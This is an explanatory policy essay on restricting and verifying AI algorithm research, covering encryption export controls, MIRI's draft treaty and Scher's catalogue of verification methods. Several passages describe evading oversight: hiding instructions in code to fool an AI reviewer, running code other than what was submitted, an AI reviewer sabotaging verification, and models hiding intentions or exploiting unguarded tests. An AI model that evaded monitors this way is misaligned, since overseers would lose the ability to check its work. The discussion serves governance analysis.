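Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "restricted" from the moment someone produces them, whether or not that person works for the government. Lawyers call such data "born secret". In 1979, the government used the rule to win a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. No higher court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional.

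The "born secret" doctrine suits nuclear weapons better than AI. An official can recognise a bomb design, and someone who steals one still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. A better optimiser helps train both medical models and dangerous ones. A rule covering "data on the design of advanced AI" would make much of the field's daily work, including the experiment logs of Anthropic's 30,000 research agents, secret as soon as it was written down.

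Governments have also asked scientists to submit papers for review before publication. From 1981, American cryptographers could choose to send drafts to the National Security Agency (NSA), which objected to very few. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets. By the time the board approved revised papers the following spring, one of the scientists had already presented his results at a conference.

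AI companies already do most of this reviewing themselves, since most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue came from industry. Compulsory review would mainly affect universities and the developers that still publish.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has already tried to stop an algorithm from spreading. Until 1996 its export rules classed most encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies could easily get permission to export only weak versions, usually with keys of 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all:

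2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² and 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

Because of US export controls, Netscape offered one web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle computers at his institute and nearby schools.

The government couldn't contain the strong versions either. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the matter. The rules exempted printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code of a later version on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it there. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the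 United States.

American companies complained that the controls on encryption cost them sales without making anyone safer. In January 2000 the government let them export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review. Anyone could post open source encryption code online after notifying the government.

The export controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which was useful to the NSA. They also did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export" keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

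### Code as speech

Two academics challenged the encryption rules under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the rules changed before the rehearing took place.

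Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that code has a function beyond expressing ideas, which the government may regulate if it has a good enough reason. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules.

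*Bernstein* and *Junger* are therefore weaker precedents than people often suppose, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. They would still help a researcher who wanted to publish a training method or its code. Weights are a harder case, because people don't exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers. The free-speech argument is weakest for a company that doesn't want to publish, since a duty to protect its own secrets doesn't stop it from saying anything it wants to say.

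### What carries over to AI

Encryption software ran on any home computer, so a copied program was immediately useful. A stolen method for training frontier models is much less useful to someone without thousands of chips, so secrecy and limits on chip exports can support each other.

The American government was also trying to contain ideas that were already in textbooks. The leading AI companies, by contrast, don't publish their best methods, so a government would only have to help them keep those secrets. Other developers could still discover the methods independently, because many of those Barnett studied took very little hardware to develop. Chinese developers also invent their own methods, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

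The old encryption rules let companies look up the permitted key length, but current AI policy offers no such clarity. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts those rules with the secret framework the government now uses to review frontier models, and suggests publishing the capabilities that trigger a review. That could work for finished models, but nobody has found an equivalent of key length for training methods.

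### Slower spread against outside scrutiny

Keeping methods secret for longer gives the leading developers more time before others catch up. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a rival that learns everything m months late needs

g^(m/12)

times as much computation to match the leader. At the traditional estimate of 3× a year, a six-month delay costs the rival a factor of 1.7. At MIRI's median of 16×, it costs a factor of 4. These are upper limits, because rivals make discoveries themselves. A delay would also help regulators, since small developers would take longer to build dangerous models with less computation than the legal thresholds.

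Secrecy also harms safety, though, because many findings about safety are also findings about training. For example, OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model's chain of thought can teach it to hide its intentions. They thereby warned other developers against a method they might have been tempted to use. A rule that made reinforcement-learning methods secret could have prevented OpenAI from sharing that warning.

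Outsiders also find mistakes that insiders miss. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a classified algorithm but let the government recover the keys. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the recovery system because its check value was only 16 bits long, so a computer could try all 65,536 possibilities fairly quickly.

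Companies usually protect a secret by dividing it, so that each engineer sees only part of the system. An engineer who could read the optimiser but not the reward would never notice that Run B's tests were unguarded. Classification would restrict access further. Outside reviewers, who are already very scarce, might need security clearances, and an employee who warned the public about a training run might be committing a crime. Only a few companies and officials would then know how the most capable models work, and almost nobody else could challenge their claims about those models.

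Requiring large developers to protect their unpublished methods looks more defensible than controlling public research. Current laws don't clearly require this, because the security provisions in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act concern weights, models and infrastructure. A law that did should also guarantee access for regulators and auditors, and let developers publish findings about dangerous training practices even when they reveal something about the developers' methods.

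## International limits on algorithm research and their verification

A secrecy rule can keep a training method from foreigners, but it does not stop the method's owner from using and improving it. Some researchers want governments to stop part of that work by treaty. The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

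The proposed treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely. That might take decades, and people would keep using existing models in the meantime. The case for the treaty rests on the risk of human extinction, which its proponents say many experts put at around 10%. A government that thinks the risk is tiny would have little reason to accept the treaty's restrictions.

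### Limits on training runs

The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times that much computation. Developers would need approval before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could train freely below 10²². For models that existed when the treaty took effect, the ban on further training would start at 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

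A limit on chips supports the limit on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, assuming the chips run at peak speed. At the speed Meta achieved, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

To get approval, a developer would submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China, both on site, would check that the code uses only whitelisted methods. Both would have to agree in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The technical body could also request checkpoints during the run and order a pause.

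These inspectors would see the reward, so they could tell a small version of Run A from a small version of Run B. But the whitelist probably wouldn't stop Run B, because rewarding a model when its code passes tests is a familiar method. To stop it, an inspector would have to notice that the tests were unguarded and insist that they be fixed.

### The research that Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds of research:

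- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation it needs;
- methods for spreading training over many sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay free if it did not advance general abilities.

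The technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues cite the American "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons data as a precedent.

A research controls division, with a representative from each member country, would interpret these categories and could propose moving the boundary between them. The United States and China could each veto a change. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. For example, if an American company discovered a method that cut training computation tenfold, the director-general could prohibit it immediately, but the ban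 would end after 30 days if the United States did not approve it.

### Why chip limits would not be enough

Without research limits, better algorithms would make the treaty's FLOP limits less effective over time, as they would any fixed threshold. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² after 4.2 years, and anyone could then train it without approval. At MIRI's later median estimate of 16× a year, the same reduction would happen in 1.7 years.

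Governments could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller clusters. But if algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and home computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

They also worry that a sudden algorithmic advance could make the thresholds obsolete before anyone revised them. By one estimate, the Transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need very little computation from the start.

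*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated a slower rate of 2.23× a year, at which the hundredfold fall would take 5.7 years. Governments would have more time, but a treaty meant to last for decades would still need some way to deal with better algorithms.

### Two versions of the treaty

MIRI staff have published two versions of the treaty, which set up different institutions. The coalition version described above gives most of the power to the United States and China. The other version, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates an International Superintelligence Agency. In that version, *Article III* sets out the agency's structure, *Article IV* the rules on training, *Article VIII* the restrictions on research, and *Article IX* the ways of verifying them.

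| | Coalition version | Agency version |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries |
| Council decisions | Consensus, with a veto for each member | Usually a majority |
| Restricted training methods | Those that significantly raise general capabilities or dramatically cut computation | Any that improve the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models |
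| Other approaches to AI | Restricted if they would materially advance superintelligence | Restricted as a category |
| Details of declared training runs | Shared with the United States and China | Confidential unless the run breaks the treaty |
| Tracking of certain researchers | Employment | Employment and whereabouts |

In the agency version, a majority could outvote the United States or China on which research is banned. Two-thirds of the council is a quorum, so with ten members present, six votes would be enough. Neither country is likely to give up control over its leading technology on those terms. The coalition version looks more acceptable to both, but it relies on them to police each other.

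### Scher's catalogue of verification methods

A research ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers three kinds of violator:

- **A secret state project.** It has skilled security staff and perhaps its own hidden data centres, and inspectors may not know it exists.
- **An established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.** Inspectors know where it is, and it generally obeys the law, but it has the expertise to make rapid progress.
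- **Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources.** They would probably progress slowly, unless they found an entirely new approach.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, pre-registration of research, record-keeping |
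| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, monitoring of what models write |
| Spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Protecting model weights, algorithms and data from theft |

In this informal catalogue, Scher ordered the mechanisms in each group by a rough judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, and did not test any against someone trying to evade it. Five of the 28 mechanisms aren't verification in the usual sense, including public warnings from national leaders that secret projects are a serious offence. Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

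The study doesn't define which research to restrict. This keeps the catalogue useful for different treaties, but without a definition nobody can estimate how often an inspector would miss a violation or wrongly accuse a laboratory.

### Whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a secret project. Under the draft treaty, an engineer, supplier or official could report a violation through a secure channel, anonymously if they wished. Inspectors would receive whatever information that person had, such as the location of an undeclared data centre or copies of its research notes, and would protect the person's identity. Governments would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent a report. These protections cover far more people than California's SB 53 does.

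Scher also suggests paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government running a secret AI project is unlikely to pay a penalty, so the treaty body would need another source of money for rewards. Scher and colleagues add that countries might see such payments as bribing their citizens to betray them.

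Whistleblowing would miss a project whose staff were few and loyal, or didn't know what they were working on. A good tip also has to lead to an inspection. In the coalition version, the council must approve each "challenge inspection" by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The agency version requires only a majority.

Once the coalition's council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. That is plenty of time to erase files, though officials could make it harder to move the chips by watching the site and searching vehicles leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but no country has ever used it.

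### Automated review of code

For declared organisations, Scher favours having an AI system read all research and production code, and possibly experiment logs and internal documents. The human inspector would receive only findings that bear on compliance, such as a warning that a file contains a new training algorithm. To protect the company's other secrets, the inspector would not see the code itself.

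Having an AI review code could work well at an established company that mostly wants to obey the rules, and it would cover more code than a resident auditor could read. But the AI can review only what the company gives it. Engineers could keep restricted code on a personal laptop, or hide instructions in the submitted code that trick the AI into approving it. Scher also raises the possibility that the AI might try to sabotage verification.

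Inspectors would need proof that the system had reviewed the same code the company later ran. They could compare cryptographic hashes of the two, but they would still have to trust the machine that reported the hash of the running code. Commercial tools already review code for bugs and security flaws, so most of the remaining work is adapting them to detect treaty violations and making them hard to fool.

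### Registering research in advance

Pre-registration would require researchers in high-risk fields to submit their plans to inspectors before starting work. Each plan would include the research question, the proposed method and probably the computation required. Automated screening could give quick answers without people reading most of the plans. Hospitals and universities already review studies on people in advance, though much more slowly.

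Scher sees this mainly as a way to prevent accidental violations. A laboratory caught doing unregistered work also couldn't easily claim that it had misunderstood the boundary. The measure would not detect a laboratory that deliberately registered nothing.

It would also miss accidental discoveries. Suppose a team registers a plan to train a medical-imaging model on fewer scans, and its new optimiser turns out to cut the computation needed for any large neural network. The result may be prohibited even though the plan was lawful. The draft treaty would have each country set up secure channels for reporting and containing such discoveries. Some researchers might be tempted not to report, because they would lose the credit for an important result.

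### Looking for unknown methods in a training run

Scher considers it especially valuable to review the training code run on monitored clusters. Before a run, the developer submits all the code, and reviewers check whether each method is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. An unfamiliar method suggests that someone has done restricted research. Here too, an automated reviewer could keep the code confidential by reporting only the suspicious parts to human inspectors.

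In a hypothetical case, researchers at a secret site with 32 H100s, twice the number allowed outside a monitored facility, discover an optimiser that cuts training computation fivefold. They want to use it in a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is below the treaty's ban, but the optimiser would make the model as capable as one that previously took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the speed Meta achieved, the secret site would need about two years for this run. A declared cluster of 2,000 H100s could finish it in 12 days. The researchers therefore have a strong reason to use the declared cluster, where they must submit their code.

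A reviewer would compare the developer's optimiser with those on the whitelist. Giving an unlisted optimiser a listed name would not help much, because the reviewer could run it and the real listed optimiser on the same inputs and compare how they change the parameters. Differences larger than rounding errors would show that the two are not the same. If the developer then claimed to have invented the optimiser lawfully, inspectors could ask for the registered research plan and the experiment logs.

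The finished model could give inspectors a second clue if it scored far above other models trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Scher cautions that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its inputs, so an unexpectedly high score could justify only further investigation.

The developer has several ways around the review:

- It could submit ordinary code and run something else. Inspectors would need to repeat parts of the training to find out, much as in proof of training data.
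- It could put the improvement into the data. The secret site might use its new methods to write better training examples, which the declared cluster would then process with a listed optimiser. Scher accepts that such improvements could be difficult to detect, or even to define.
- It could use a larger secret site. With 200 H100s, the run would take less than four months and never reach a declared cluster.

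A successful review would stop the developer from using the method on the largest clusters and give intelligence agencies something specific to investigate. It would not reveal where the secret site was, and the method might have come from a country outside the treaty.

### Small sites and automated research

Scher calls undeclared data centres the hardest problem for verification. Barnett's study found that about half of the innovations it examined needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty permits unmonitored clusters twice as large, so someone violating the research limits might not have to break the chip rules.

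AI agents make verification harder. As long as research depends on people, inspectors can monitor the researchers. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in announcements and papers for six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top developers employ about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could interview that many people. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips, a copy of a capable model and a few people to run them.

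The draft treaty concentrates on preventing new training. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance the research substantially on their own. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, so a treaty signed now would probably also have to control what existing models do. Scher's catalogue includes classifiers that would check prompts and answers for signs of restricted research, but they work only on monitored chips, and users may disguise their requests.

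Automated research is easier to inspect in one respect, because governments can record everything an AI agent does without invading anyone's privacy. Recording a scientist this way would raise serious legal and moral objections.

### Vague boundaries and the risk of repression

Much of Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically". An optimiser that saves 10% is probably lawful and one that saves 90% probably isn't, but many real discoveries fall in between. Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research, so a cautious official might block findings like OpenAI's warning about penalising the chain of thought.

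The agency version avoids some of this uncertainty by restricting any improvement in capability or efficiency. That makes it easier to apply, but it also restricts far more harmless work. The whitelist is clearer still, because a developer can look up whether a method is allowed. However, it governs only training runs above 10²² FLOP, and someone has to decide which new methods to add.

Checking compliance with the ban could also give governments a pretext to watch and punish scientists. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on work computers, sting operations and polygraph tests, whose reliability for screening is unproven. The agency version would track the locations of certain researchers. A repressive government could use any of these powers against critics with machine learning expertise. In the United States, a ban on teaching or publishing prohibited research would face the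 free-speech objections that courts considered in the encryption cases.

Scher acknowledges the danger of political repression and notes that whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon, since to everyone else the surveillance would do certain harm for a speculative benefit.

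### Checking narrower rules

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine the easier problem of how countries could confidentially oversee AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips. One rule they consider would let developers release a powerful model widely only after someone had evaluated its risks to international security.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification, so that the others may still work if one fails. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attack. Baker and colleagues also warn that such a system needs safeguards against abuse.

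A rule like this doesn't require inspectors to find sets of chips as small as eight H100s, and scientists could go on publishing. But it would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues' draft is meant to prevent this, but it would restrict research much more.

Countries could also combine the two ideas by reviewing code only from large declared runs and checking it only for specific practices. They might agree that graders must not read a model's chain of thought, or that a model must not be able to edit its own tests. An inspector could then distinguish Run A from Run B without deciding whether a method was new or how much it might advance AI. Countries would disagree about which practices to include, but they could start with a few.

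### Whether governments would sign

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The United States would have to give up its lead, and its companies could no longer train anything like their current models. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that members could respond to a superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on its facilities. By joining, a government would accept in advance that such attacks are lawful, even against its own facilities.

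MIRI replies that a crisis or a change in public opinion often creates political will that had seemed absent. It proposes that the United States and China begin with smaller steps. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits they could verify.

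In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House expected the next exchange by November, and China's State Council expected it in November.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods would reveal little about training, and the plans he described did not include giving notice of large training runs.

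After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and sets no limit on training or research.

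Trump's remarks on regulation are mixed. At the summit he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He later said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Those remarks leave room for an incident channel, and perhaps for shared testing standards, but hardly for a ban on better algorithms. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
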